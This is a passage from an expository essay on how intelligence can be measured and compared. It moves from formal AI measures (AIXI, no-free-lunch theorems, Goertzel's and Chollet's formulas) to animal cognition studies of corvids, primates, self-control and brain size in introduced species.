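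Testers can't simply allow only natural machines, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to compare machines by how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the calculation does not converge. A tester could instead require that some standard machine can simulate the chosen one with a short program, but someone would then have to choose the standard machine. Such a limit on complexity also might not exclude every bad machine, because the extra length in the dogmatic construction depends partly on how complicated the favoured routine is, and doing nothing is very simple.

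*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's failures become less serious if it explores more. Exploration helps the agent escape bad initial beliefs but doesn't correct bad weights in the test. It is also dangerous where mistakes can kill, as when a person tests wild mushrooms by eating them. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent that eventually does well by one technical standard, but it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet that standard by falling into an inescapable trap and then acting as well as possible where hardly any reward is available.

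### Why treating all problems equally does not help

Giving equal weight to every problem in a finite set is a way to avoid favouring anybody, but it can make it impossible to rank methods by their average performance. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search methods in 1997, in their *no free lunch theorem*. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that the theorem assumes a finite number of places to search, a finite number of values that each place can have, and an equal weight for every possible way of assigning values to places. Under these assumptions, all methods that never search the same place twice perform equally well on average.

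Suppose the mathematician has found three burrows in a row, each of which either holds a hare or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. If she has time to check two burrows, she finds at least one hare in six of the eight arrangements, whichever burrows she picks. Letting the first result guide her second choice makes no difference, because whatever the first burrow holds, each of the others holds a hare in half of the remaining arrangements. Careful reasoning therefore does no better than picking burrows at random.

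The result depends on all arrangements being equally likely. Suppose instead that exactly two of the three burrows hold hares, and that these two are always next to each other. Both possible arrangements then have a hare in the middle burrow. Someone who has noticed the pattern checks the middle burrow and always finds a hare, while someone who checks an end burrow first finds one there only half the time. If hares could also occupy the two end burrows, with the middle one empty, this advantage would disappear, because each burrow would hold a hare in two of the three arrangements.

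In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of problems if and only if the set contains every reshuffling of each of its problems and all the problems are equally likely. They show that very few possible sets contain all their reshufflings, and argue that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to be among them.

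The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an ability that is broad within the actual world, because that world is structured. Some critics use the theorem against universal intelligence, and others use it against the whole idea of artificial general intelligence. Legg and Hutter give the first group a similar reply, that their measure does not weight environments equally. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the same point about machine learning, arguing that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks match that structure well.

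This reply keeps the idea of broad ability but makes it depend on a kind of fit. Chollet takes the theorem's main lesson to be that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about it. Humans are born with some of these assumptions, such as that objects do not suddenly vanish, and he regards them as the source of our ability to learn rather than a limit on it. If he is right, every ability depends at least partly on fit. However, expecting objects to persist is useful in a forest, a city and a salt marsh, while knowing where berries grow in one valley is useful only there. A measure of intelligence might still try to discount that local knowledge.

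### Stating which environments count

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that the weights are a choice and makes that choice part of the definition. Legg and Hutter quote his informal definition of intelligence from 2006, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". In 2010, he proposed a formal measure called *pragmatic general intelligence*. In simplified notation, it is

*G*(*π*) = Σ *p*(*μ*) × *q*(*g*, *μ*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*)

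Here *p*(*μ*) is the weight of environment *μ*, *q*(*g*, *μ*) is the weight of goal *g* in that environment, and *V* is how well the agent is expected to achieve the goal there. The sum covers all combinations of environments and goals. The main difference from universal intelligence is that a researcher can choose *p* to represent the environments an agent is likely to meet, without having to base it on the length of a program.

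Two people who rank agents A and B differently can then trace their disagreement to their choice of *p*. One may be using a *p* of 0.8 for the forest, and the other a *p* of one third for each environment. Both rankings are correct for the weights they use, so either person would have to defend a choice of *p* to claim that one agent is simply more intelligent.

But making the choice explicit does not remove the effect of existing fit, since inborn routines still count fully toward the score. Goertzel also proposed a version that takes account of the computing resources an agent uses, which would count against a gigantic table of answers. Legg and Hutter oppose including efficiency in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Efficiency is also a poor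 way to detect inherited fit, since instincts usually take very little computation.

### Discounting what the learner started with

Chollet tries to exclude adaptedness directly from his measure of intelligence, which compares the skill a system acquires with the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. In his sense, only the system that learns can be intelligent, not the *skill program* it produces, which has a fixed ability to do one task. For example, a procedure for training game-playing programs is a learning system, and a chess program it produces is a skill program.

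In simplified notation, a task that a system learns to do well enough contributes

*v* × *D* / (*P* + *E*)

to its intelligence, where *v* is the value of the skill, *D* is the difficulty of generalising, *P* is the system's priors and *E* is its experience. The overall score is an average over a chosen set of tasks.

Chollet defines these quantities using the shortest program that does the task well enough. *P* is the share of that program's information that the system contains before training. If the program is 100 bits long and someone who had the untrained system would need only 20 more bits to write it, *P* is 0.8.

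*E* is the relevant new information in the system's experience, measured as a share of the same program. Information that is irrelevant or already familiar doesn't count. If the system fails to absorb relevant information, that information counts again the next time it appears, so slow learning increases *E* and lowers the score.

*D* measures how far the task goes beyond the system's training. It is the share of the full solution that would still be missing if one already had the untrained system and the simplest program that handles every training situation perfectly. In Chollet's example, a learner must label numbers as true or false. In training it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails in the test, where −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets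 the right answer. The simplest rule that fits past situations is therefore not always the best one for new situations, which is a further reason for caution about Occam's razor.

Suppose that the bear and the mathematician both become equally good at finding food in a forest, with these invented figures:

| | Priors (*P*) | Experience (*E*) | Difficulty (*D*) | *D* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
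| Bear | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Mathematician | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Slower mathematician | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The bear scores lowest although all three end up with the same skill. Its priors lower its score because they both increase the denominator and limit *D*, since an animal can't later be missing a part of the solution it started with. Apart from a small technical correction, *D* can never be more than 1 − *P*. An animal born with the complete solution would have a *D* of zero and score zero on this task, however well it survived. This is how the measure is meant to remove adaptedness.

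Death can still distort the result. The full formula averages over the possible courses of a system's experience, and only those that lead to sufficient skill add to the score. Suppose the mathematician would freeze or starve in nine winters out of ten before she had learned enough. Her score would then fall from 0.60 to 0.06, below that of a bear that always survives. Chollet mentions that a version of the measure could also account for the risks of learning. To measure how well she learns, a researcher would have to keep her warm and fed while she learns, which would remove the survival test.

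This measure also still requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much weight to give each skill. Chollet acknowledges that the choice is subjective, rejects a single absolute scale like Legg and Hutter's, and recommends concentrating on tasks that matter to humans. Two researchers who chose different tasks could therefore still rank agents A and B in opposite orders.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday concept of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. For example, a doctor who has stopped learning can still show intelligence by diagnosing difficult illnesses.

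### Why priors are the weak step

The discount is only as accurate as the estimate of *P*. Calculating *P* exactly requires the shortest program for living through a winter, which nobody has, and a complete description of the bear's mind at birth. There is no general procedure for finding the shortest program, even when the task is fully defined.

With only a rough estimate, the ranking would depend on a guess about how much of a bear's skill is inborn. If another biologist thought that bears learn more from their mothers than the table's figures imply, and put the bear's priors at 0.4 and its experience at 0.6, *D* could be as high as 0.6. That would raise the bear's score from 0.10 to 0.60, the same as the mathematician's.

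It is also unclear what should count as a prior. Chollet wants to discount inborn knowledge about the world but not inborn strategies for learning, since he thinks those strategies are intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective. The brain's system for navigating flat ground, for example, could count as either. His formula does not draw this boundary, because *P* covers any relevant information in the untrained system, including how it learns. Applied strictly, the formula could penalise a system for being a well-designed learner.

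The discount does not apply to bodily traits. Thick fur, for example, makes staying warm much easier, but it does not add to *P* because it is not knowledge.

Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing the priors that a test assumes. His own list covers basic ideas about objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and geometry, and he used it as the basis for the puzzles that later became the ARC-AGI tests. Developmental psychologists have proposed that humans are born with these ideas, and he believes that many other animals share most of them.

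The tester now looks for tasks on which two subjects' prior knowledge differs little, instead of measuring the difference and correcting for it. This is feasible for two people from the same town but much harder for a bear and a mathematician, because the tester has to show that neither species has an inborn advantage at the task.

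## Laboratory comparisons of animal species

Comparative psychologists, who study how different species behave and learn, have tried for more than a century to compare animals on equal terms. A laboratory suits this work because slow learners survive there and the experimenter can set problems that no animal meets in the wild. But a laboratory is also an environment, and some species fit it better than others. A rat will run along a narrow alley for food pellets, while another animal may be too frightened to move or may not want the food.

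The psychologist Euan Macphail thought that this difficulty undermined most of what his field had found. In 1982 he surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that none had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two non-human species. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987), he argued that psychologists should therefore accept the *null hypothesis* that no such difference exists, until someone produced good evidence against it. He made an exception only for humans, who solve a far wider range of problems than other animals. He suggested that humans have the same basic intelligence as other vertebrates, plus an inborn device for acquiring language.

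### Reasons for failing a test

Macphail's argument depends on what the psychologist M. E. Bitterman had called *contextual variables*, which are differences between species that affect their performance without being differences in intelligence. One species may see the test objects less clearly, have wings when the task requires hands, or find the reward less attractive. An experimenter can't remove such differences by treating both species alike. For example, if a goldfish and a rat both go without food for a day, nobody can say whether they are equally hungry.

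Bitterman's remedy was *systematic variation*. To find out whether a species fails because it isn't hungry enough, the experimenter repeats the test at many levels of hunger. If the species fails at all of them, and another species succeeds at nearly all of them, hunger probably doesn't explain the failure. The experimenter then varies the type of reward, the size of the apparatus and so on in the same way.

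Few researchers have the time for this, and Macphail used Bitterman's own work on goldfish to show what can happen without it. Rats that had been running for 256 food pellets slowed down sharply when the reward fell to 16, and ran even more slowly than rats that had never received more than 16, as if disappointed. Goldfish that had been swimming for 40 worms did not slow down when they got only four. Bitterman inferred that goldfish, unlike rats, cannot form expectations. On his account, they learn to respond to a stimulus but not that one stimulus goes with another.

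However, rats don't always slow down either. They keep up their speed in an alley when the reward is a sugar solution and the experimenter weakens it. Bitterman later showed that goldfish do link one stimulus with another, an ability that he had denied them and that the experiment with worms had failed to reveal. He trained them to nose a target on which each colour always appeared with a particular line. He then rewarded them for choosing one colour over another, and they learned more quickly to choose the line that had appeared with the rewarded colour.

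Macphail also defended artificial tasks, which many biologists considered unfair to animals. A species that finds food efficiently in its own forest may have a general ability to learn or only a set of routines for that forest, and observing it there for longer will not show which. Testing it on tasks unlike anything in its natural life can help. If the species failed every such task, we could begin to suspect that it had only the routines.

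Some critics replied that success at artificial tasks might be a by-product of some specialised ability. Macphail answered that animals from very different habitats show much the same kinds of learning in the laboratory, and that it would be strange if many different specialisations had the same by-product. He thought that vertebrates share a device for detecting which events cause which, because detecting causes is useful in every habitat.

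### Whether any evidence could refute Macphail

The published responses to Macphail's article were mostly hostile. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, quote one that called his hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Critics often complained that no experiment could prove him wrong, because he could always blame a failure on another contextual variable. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, report that Macphail himself admitted there is no finite list of such variables to work through. Zentall, who is broadly sympathetic to the hypothesis, concedes in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* that it may be impossible to disprove.

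Systematic variation cannot rule out every excuse for an animal's failure, but it can make the remaining ones implausible, and most scientific claims have no stronger support. Colombo and Scarf add that some excuses are weaker than others from the start. Few people would blame a failure on a slight difference in picture size, for instance, but equipment that kept an animal from seeing the pictures properly would be a good explanation.

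Macphail would accept a difference between species only after one species had failed consistently in a series of tests. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, called this condition unfair because journals are reluctant to publish failures. If he is right, evidence that could refute Macphail's hypothesis might exist but never be published.

Macphail's survey is weaker evidence that species are equally intelligent than it seems. If no test can separate intelligence from hunger, eyesight and dexterity, psychologists will fail to demonstrate a difference in intelligence whether or not there is one. The survey is therefore a reason not to claim that rats are cleverer than goldfish, but a much weaker reason to believe that they are equally clever.

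Evidence against the hypothesis has grown since 1987. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that research on birds shows that species differ in intelligence and that some intelligent behaviour involves more than learning associations. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites experiments in which monkeys and other non-human primates learned to sort pictures into categories faster when they could use a single feature and ignore the rest, but pigeons did not. A lack of motivation could explain a low score but not this difference, because a pigeon that didn't care about the reward would presumably learn both kinds of category slowly.

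### Birds that live on stored food

The best-known evidence for adaptive specialisation also comes from comparing a species' results on two similar tasks. Balda and Kamil's *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* describes four members of the crow family that live on and around the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona. All four bury pine seeds in autumn and dig them up later, but they depend on the seeds to different degrees. Clark's nutcracker lives highest up, where winters are hardest. It can carry up to 95 seeds in a pouch under its tongue and fly 22 km to bury them. Pinyon jays also rely heavily on their stores, while western scrub jays and Mexican jays live lower down and rely on them less.

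If natural selection has shaped memory for this one problem, the birds that depend most on stored food should be best at remembering places. Several experiments fit this prediction. In one, the birds buried seeds in a room and came back 10, 60, 150 or 250 days later, and nutcrackers and pinyon jays made fewer errors than the other two species. In another, each bird emptied four holes in the floor, left for five minutes, and returned to the same four holes plus four new ones, of which only the new ones held seeds. All four species began at a similar level, but nutcrackers and pinyon jays learned faster and became more accurate.

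These results alone don't show a specialised memory, because nutcrackers could simply be more intelligent than scrub jays, or calmer in a laboratory. In *Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests* (1995), Olson and colleagues, including Balda and Kamil, tested the same birds on two versions of one task. In the colour version, a red or green spot appeared on a screen. The bird pecked it, went to the back of the box to peck a light, and returned to find both colours on the screen. It got food if it chose the colour that had not appeared the first time. In the spatial version, the bird saw a spot in one of two positions and later had to choose the other position.

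The researchers adjusted the delay for each bird, lengthening it by 0.1 seconds after a correct choice and shortening it by 0.2 seconds after an error. These changes balance when a bird makes two correct choices for every error, so the delay should settle at the longest one at which the bird can still choose correctly about two thirds of the time.

The four species did not differ significantly on the colour version. If anything, the two jays that live in permanent groups, the pinyon and Mexican jays, did best. Nutcrackers did much better than all three jays on the spatial version.

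Balda and Kamil argue that this rules out general intelligence as the explanation, because a generally more intelligent species should have led on both versions. It also rules out many contextual variables. The versions differed in whether the bird had to remember a colour or a place, but they used the same birds, box, screen and food, so a difference in hunger, tameness or pecking skill should have affected both. Better judgement of distance doesn't seem to explain the nutcrackers' lead either, since Gibson and Kamil (2005), in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, found that nutcrackers were worse than scrub jays and pinyon jays at telling slightly different distances apart.

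The colour result is still weak evidence on its own, because a real difference may not reach statistical significance. The colour version might also have been too hard to reveal a general advantage. *Sex Differences in Spatial Memory in Brown-Headed Cowbirds* similarly notes that cowbirds did better at remembering places than colours, perhaps only because the colours were harder to tell apart or remember.

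Balda and Kamil describe a more convincing case, a task on which nutcrackers did clearly worse than the jays. Birds watched from a cage while another member of their species buried seeds. A day later, pinyon and Mexican jays that had only watched found the seeds as accurately as the birds that had buried them. Nutcrackers that had watched did not, although nutcrackers were the most accurate of the three species at finding seeds they had buried themselves. These results fit how the birds live. Nutcrackers store food alone or in small family groups, while the two jays live in flocks and can learn from what others do.

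Species that rely more on stored food do not always do better on tests of spatial memory. Pinyon jays depend heavily on stored seeds, but in Olson and colleagues' spatial test they did no better than jays that depend less on stored seeds. *A comparison of four corvid species* (Gould-Beierle, 2000) used a different arrangement of holes in a room and found that pinyon and scrub jays did better than nutcrackers. The link between reliance on stored food and spatial memory seems to depend on the kind of spatial memory tested.

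A specialised ability may be learned rather than inborn. A skill that an animal practises every autumn can become as narrow and automatic as an instinct, and a difference between adult birds doesn't show how much of it comes from practice. A species with a specialised ability can also have a general ability to learn. All four species learned to peck coloured spots on a screen, which has little to do with burying seeds. Macphail had written that if particular species turned out to be specially prepared to learn certain things, this would add to the general mechanisms without replacing them.

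### A general factor across primates

If vertebrates share general mechanisms of learning, some species may have better versions of them than others. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, looked for such differences without setting any tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of four kinds of behaviour in living primates:

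- innovation, meaning new solutions to problems;
- learning from others;
- using tools;
- extracting hidden food, such as nuts from shells.

They took reports of a fifth behaviour, deceiving other animals, from an earlier collection. Because there are more reports on well-studied species, they corrected each species' figures for the amount of research on it. The final sample had 62 species.

Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. The ten correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Reader and colleagues then calculated the single component that best summarises all five measures. Tool use had a correlation of 0.88 with this component, and deception had the lowest, at 0.74. The component therefore accounts for 77% of the variation in tool use and 55% of the variation in deception (the squares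 of their correlations). The average across all five measures is 65%, compared with about 20% if the measures were unrelated.

Apes scored higher on this component than the other groups, with a mean of 1.55. The means for Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians such as lemurs were between −0.02 and −0.48 and did not differ significantly. Among the monkeys, however, capuchins, macaques and baboons also scored high. Reader and colleagues conclude that high general intelligence evolved at least four times among primates, rather than in a single progression leading to humans.

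The component resembles the g factor, but it describes differences between species rather than individuals. It doesn't show that one brain mechanism produces all five kinds of behaviour, because other causes could produce the same pattern. Nimble fingers would help a species both to use tools and to extract food, the pair with the highest correlation, but would help less with deception. The counts partly reflect where each species lives, since a monkey has more reasons to use tools in a habitat full of hard nuts than in one full of soft fruit. Observers may also be quicker to describe an ape's behaviour as innovative or deceptive than a lemur's.

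Reader and colleagues reduced some of these problems. They mostly excluded cases that counted under two headings, such as an innovative use of a tool, so that one event would not create a correlation by itself. They also found that a species' innovation rate did not correlate significantly with the variety of its diet, and that species with higher scores on the general component tended to learn better in captivity. The captivity result is the most useful, because captive animals do not face the problems of their natural habitats. But *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins together made up 96% of the recorded cases of tool use in an earlier collection. Much of the evidence linking tool use to other abilities may therefore come from a few lineages.

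Balda and Kamil's findings in birds are compatible with a general component. A component that accounts for 65% of the variation leaves 35% for other influences, which could include specialisations. Four related species may also differ very little in general ability, so most of the differences between them could come from specialisations, even if general ability varies greatly across primates.

### Self-control in 36 species

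Researchers who count reports don't have to design a fair test, but they can't control what the animals faced. MacLean and colleagues (2014) instead gave the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species. Both tests measure whether an animal can hold back an action that no longer works.

In the *cylinder task*, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at one end. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one. The animal passes if it still reaches in at the end, and fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the *A-not-B task*, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place and then watches the experimenter move the food to another. The animal fails if it goes back to the old place.

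Brain volume predicted success better than anything else MacLean and colleagues examined, and social group size was not a strong predictor. Brain size is a convenient measure for biologists, who also use it to predict which animals survive in new habitats. But MacLean's sample was mostly mammals and had few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* later reported that all three birds did as well as great apes on the task of reaching round a barrier, despite having much smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* extended the result to a still smaller bird. Absolute brain size is therefore a poor guide to self-control across distantly related species.

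A more recent analysis of MacLean and colleagues' data, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, suggests a different conclusion. In the A-not-B task, an animal choosing at random among the three cups would be right a third of the time. Only the anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes) did significantly better than that. The relation with brain size also held among them but not among the other mammals. The paper presents these results as support for an older conjecture that only anthropoids have this kind of self-control.

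The evidence for such a sharp boundary is weak. The calculation used averages from only three bird species and a single average for rodents, which is too little data to show that all birds or all rodents lack an ability. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with ravens' success on the cylinder task, unless the two tasks measure different things.

*The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the study but argues that it does not show how self-control evolved. Choosing a larger reward later over a smaller one now is usually considered a more demanding form of self-control than stopping a movement. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that parrots, like apes and crows, will wait unusually long for a better reward, and asks whether the cylinder task measures their control over movement well. An animal that has never met clear plastic may peck at the food because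 it sees nothing in the way, while one that has lived behind a window for years would have an advantage unrelated to self-control.

### Young children and apes

Herrmann and colleagues (2007) used a much wider set of tasks to compare two-and-a-half-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world and others about dealing with other individuals. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children and the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, did about equally well on the physical tasks, but that the children did much better than both ape species on the social ones.

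Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children don't simply have more general intelligence than apes, because that should have put them ahead on both the physical and the social tasks. This is the same argument as the one about nutcrackers. The result suggests that humans are specialised for social learning, which would fit Henrich's view that people owe most of their survival skills to learning from others.

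However, it is hardest to treat the two species alike on the social tasks. When the partner whose gaze must be followed or whose action must be copied is a human, the ape is at a disadvantage because only the child is dealing with its own species. The equal scores on the physical tasks also don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees are equally good at physical problems, since a child of two and a half still has most of its mental development ahead of it.

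The paper on ravens found that they performed much like great apes in both areas. Ravens have no hands, so the physical tasks could be a fair comparison only if a bird could solve them with its beak.

### Fitting a test to a species

Tests of pigeons in a *radial maze* show how much such adjustments can matter. The maze has several arms leading out from a centre, with food at the end of each, and an efficient animal visits each arm only once. In 1981, researchers found that pigeons did worse than rats and inferred that pigeons have a poor memory for places they have just visited. Macphail suspected that a contextual variable explained the difference. He reported that in 1985 pigeons performed as well as the rats in the earlier study after another team made fairly small changes to the maze and the training.

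Colombo and Scarf describe a more complicated case, which tests whether pigeons have learned the idea of sameness. The bird sees a sample picture, then two others, and gets food for pecking the one that matches the sample. A bird can learn the task without any idea of sameness by memorising what to do for each arrangement of the three pictures. To tell which it has learned, the experimenter introduces new pictures. A bird that has learned to match will keep choosing correctly, while one that has only memorised arrangements will have to start again.

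Young chimpanzees took 816 trials to reach about 85% correct and then did equally well with new pictures. Monkeys could also apply what they had learned to new pictures, after training with only two pictures and a single response to the sample. Pigeons usually failed until experimenters made them peck the sample 20 times before the other pictures appeared, which drew their attention to it, and trained them with three pictures. The third picture raised the number of possible arrangements from four to 12, which made them harder to memorise. The pigeons then did as well as the monkeys with new pictures, though both species failed when the new pictures were two unfamiliar shapes.

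A test poorly suited to a species can also make it look cleverer than it is. In one experiment, pigeons trained to match red and green then matched yellow and blue with reasonable success. But pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they may only have been applying what they had learned about red and green. An experimenter who assumed that pigeons see colours as humans do would have credited them with a general concept of matching that they might not have had.

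Training with three pictures in the matching task pushes a pigeon away from memorising and towards the general rule, whereas a larger maze only helps it to show a memory it already has. The matching result shows that pigeons can learn the rule, but not that they learn it as readily as monkeys, which needed less help. Colombo and Scarf accept this and propose that species differ in intelligence mainly in how far experimenters have to adjust the conditions before an animal succeeds. On Chollet's measure, extra preparation would likewise lower a learner's score if it supplied relevant experience.

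That proposal has a weakness, because the number of adjustments a species needs also depends on how well the first version of the test suited it. The people who design these tests are primates, so they can guess what a monkey sees and wants much better than what a pigeon sees and wants. A pigeon with the same ability as a monkey would therefore probably need more adjustments.

Adjusting a test until an animal passes can introduce the opposite bias. Suppose an animal without the ability has a 10% chance of passing any version of a test by luck or by some trick. If the experimenter tries up to 20 independent versions and stops at the first success, the chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For another species that also lacks the ability but gets only one version, the chance is 10%. Fitting a test to a species removes a bias only if the other species gets the same effort, so an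 experimenter can give both the same number of versions, report all the results and repeat any success with new animals.

Another approach is to choose species that can take the same test with little adjustment. Deaner and colleagues (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others?*, point out that most primates rely heavily on sight and are good with their hands, so one procedure should suit most of them. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two even more similar species, Sumatran and Bornean orangutans, living under similar conditions in zoos. The Sumatrans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems. The two species' similar bodies, senses and surroundings make many of Macphail's explanations for such a difference unlikely, but the Sumatrans were also more cautious and less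 rough with objects. Their temperament could have improved their scores without any difference in reasoning, or it could be part of what makes them better at solving problems.

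## Animals in new habitats and in the wild

Slow learners can live comfortably in a laboratory, so tests there cannot show whether intelligence helps animals survive. People have unintentionally set up an outdoor test by carrying animals around the world as game, pets and stowaways. A lizard that reaches another continent in a crate of fruit meets predators it has never seen and insects it has never eaten. Its inherited habits suit the new place less well, so flexible behaviour should matter more there.

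Biologists compare introduced species that founded lasting populations with those that died out. Moving to a new habitat reduces a species' home advantage but doesn't eliminate it, since a frog from one rainforest may end up in another with much the same climate. Success also depends on how fast a species breeds and how many animals people release. A group of six can die out through bad luck that a group of 600 would survive.

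Nobody tested the animals' intelligence before releasing them, so researchers usually use *relative brain size* instead, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than its body size predicts. If mammals of a certain weight typically have a 10-gram brain, a species of that weight with a 12-gram brain has a relatively large one. *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size* (Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues, 2009) gives some reason to trust this measure, because it found that relative brain size in birds correlates with how often observers have reported new ways of feeding. But brains also control the senses and movement, so a bird species with a relatively large brain may survive better because of its eyesight rather than its intelligence.

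### Introduced birds and mammals

*Behavioural flexibility predicts invasion success in birds introduced to New Zealand* (Sol and Lefebvre, 2000) found that introduced species with relatively large brains and more feeding innovations were more likely to establish themselves. In 2005, Sol and other colleagues repeated the test worldwide with 645 introductions of 195 bird species, and got the same result after controlling for the effort people had put into each introduction.

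In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) then studied about 440 introductions of 66 mammal species. They counted an introduction as a success if it left a persistent population, and excluded any from the previous 20 years because it was too early to judge them. About 77% succeeded.

Species with relatively large brains succeeded more often. After the controls, the estimated effect was three times its standard error (1.94 against 0.64), so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the brain measurements are in logarithms to base 10, as is common in this field, a brain twice the expected size would multiply the odds of success by about 1.8. This would raise an average species' chance of success from 77% to about 86%.

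The number of animals released was an even stronger predictor of success. Species that use many kinds of habitat also seemed to do better, though the evidence for this was weaker. Breeding rate had no detectable effect. Sol and colleagues also tried to control for climate by checking whether a species came from the same broad region of the world as the release site, and this had no detectable effect either. This control is crude, because a single region can contain both mountains and swamps. The records often did not specify the habitat, especially for failed introductions, so some of the successful species may have been released in habitats that suited them.

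Another problem is that people choose which animals to move. If they had mostly moved clever species to places where survival was easy, intelligence would look more useful than it is. Sol and colleagues found that introduced mammals had about the same brain size relative to body size as other mammals, and they allowed for differences between regions. The result also held when they left out species with only one introduction and the deer genus *Cervus*, which people had introduced most often.

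These studies may not measure the same ability as the laboratory tests. In the self-control experiments by MacLean and colleagues, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success on the tests. Among introduced mammals, relative brain size predicted success in new habitats, but absolute brain mass had no detectable relation to it. Either self-control of that kind isn't what helps newcomers, or at least one of the two measures of brain size is a poor guide to intelligence.

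The pattern may not extend to fish. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes a study that found no effect of relative brain size across 133 introductions of 17 fish species. With so few species, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Temperament may matter too. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* links birds' move into cities to both relative brain size and how much members of a species differ in their fear of people.

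### Where smaller brains did better

In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) ran the same kind of test on 561 introductions of 72 amphibian and reptile species. They controlled for the number of separate attempts to introduce animals to each place and for the tendency of related species to have similar results. They then estimated the slope between relative brain size and success in seven regions of the world. A positive slope means that species with relatively larger brains did better.

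| Region | Slope |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.3 |
| Central and South America | 3.0 |
| South and South-East Asia | 2.6 |
| Pacific islands | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.65 |
| Europe, northern Asia and North Africa | 0.28 |
| Australasia | −1.4 |

Six of the seven slopes are positive, but this count makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. The uncertainty intervals include zero for sub-Saharan Africa, South and South-East Asia, and the Pacific islands. Sub-Saharan Africa had only two recorded failures, and South and South-East Asia had only one, far too few to show what distinguishes failures from successes.

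In Australasia, by contrast, species with smaller brains established themselves better. When Amiel and colleagues left out the two regions with very few failures, the relationship between brain size and success still differed between regions by more than chance would easily explain (*P* = 0.035, meaning that differences at least this large would arise about 3.5% of the time if the true relationship were the same everywhere).

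Amiel and colleagues suggest that food is scarce in Australasia, so animals there benefit from small brains, which use less energy. Rodents and birds that reached Australia long ago have evolved to produce fewer young, which fits this explanation. However, they did not measure the food supply where people released the animals. Their analysis also did not control for climate, diet or breeding rate, so small-brained species may have done well in Australasia for reasons unrelated to their brains.

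Whatever its cause, the reversal is a real example of the problem with agents A and B, because whether larger-brained or smaller-brained species rank higher depends on how much weight a tester gives each region.

It is also unclear whether larger brains helped in the other six regions through better learning or through sharper senses and better coordination. Amiel and colleagues leave this open because amphibians and reptiles have no structure directly comparable to the forebrain of birds and mammals, which biologists associate with flexible behaviour.

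### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

Sol and colleagues regard their results as support for the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, which holds that large brains lower mortality by letting animals respond flexibly to new or changing conditions. For example, if the berries fail one year, a bird that works out how to get insects from under bark can survive a shortage that its inherited habits could not handle. But large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to grow, so natural selection should favour them only where such shortages are common enough for the benefit to outweigh these drawbacks.

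If large brains protect animals in this way, large-brained species should live longer. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* reports lower death rates in larger-brained species, based on more than 300 wild populations of 220 bird species. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) reports that, among 384 species, those with relatively large brains also had longer maximum lifespans.

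The *expensive brain hypothesis* is another explanation for the link between large brains and long lives. Large-brained animals develop slowly and have few young, so they need long lives to leave enough descendants. Selection would then favour longevity even if intelligence did not help them survive.

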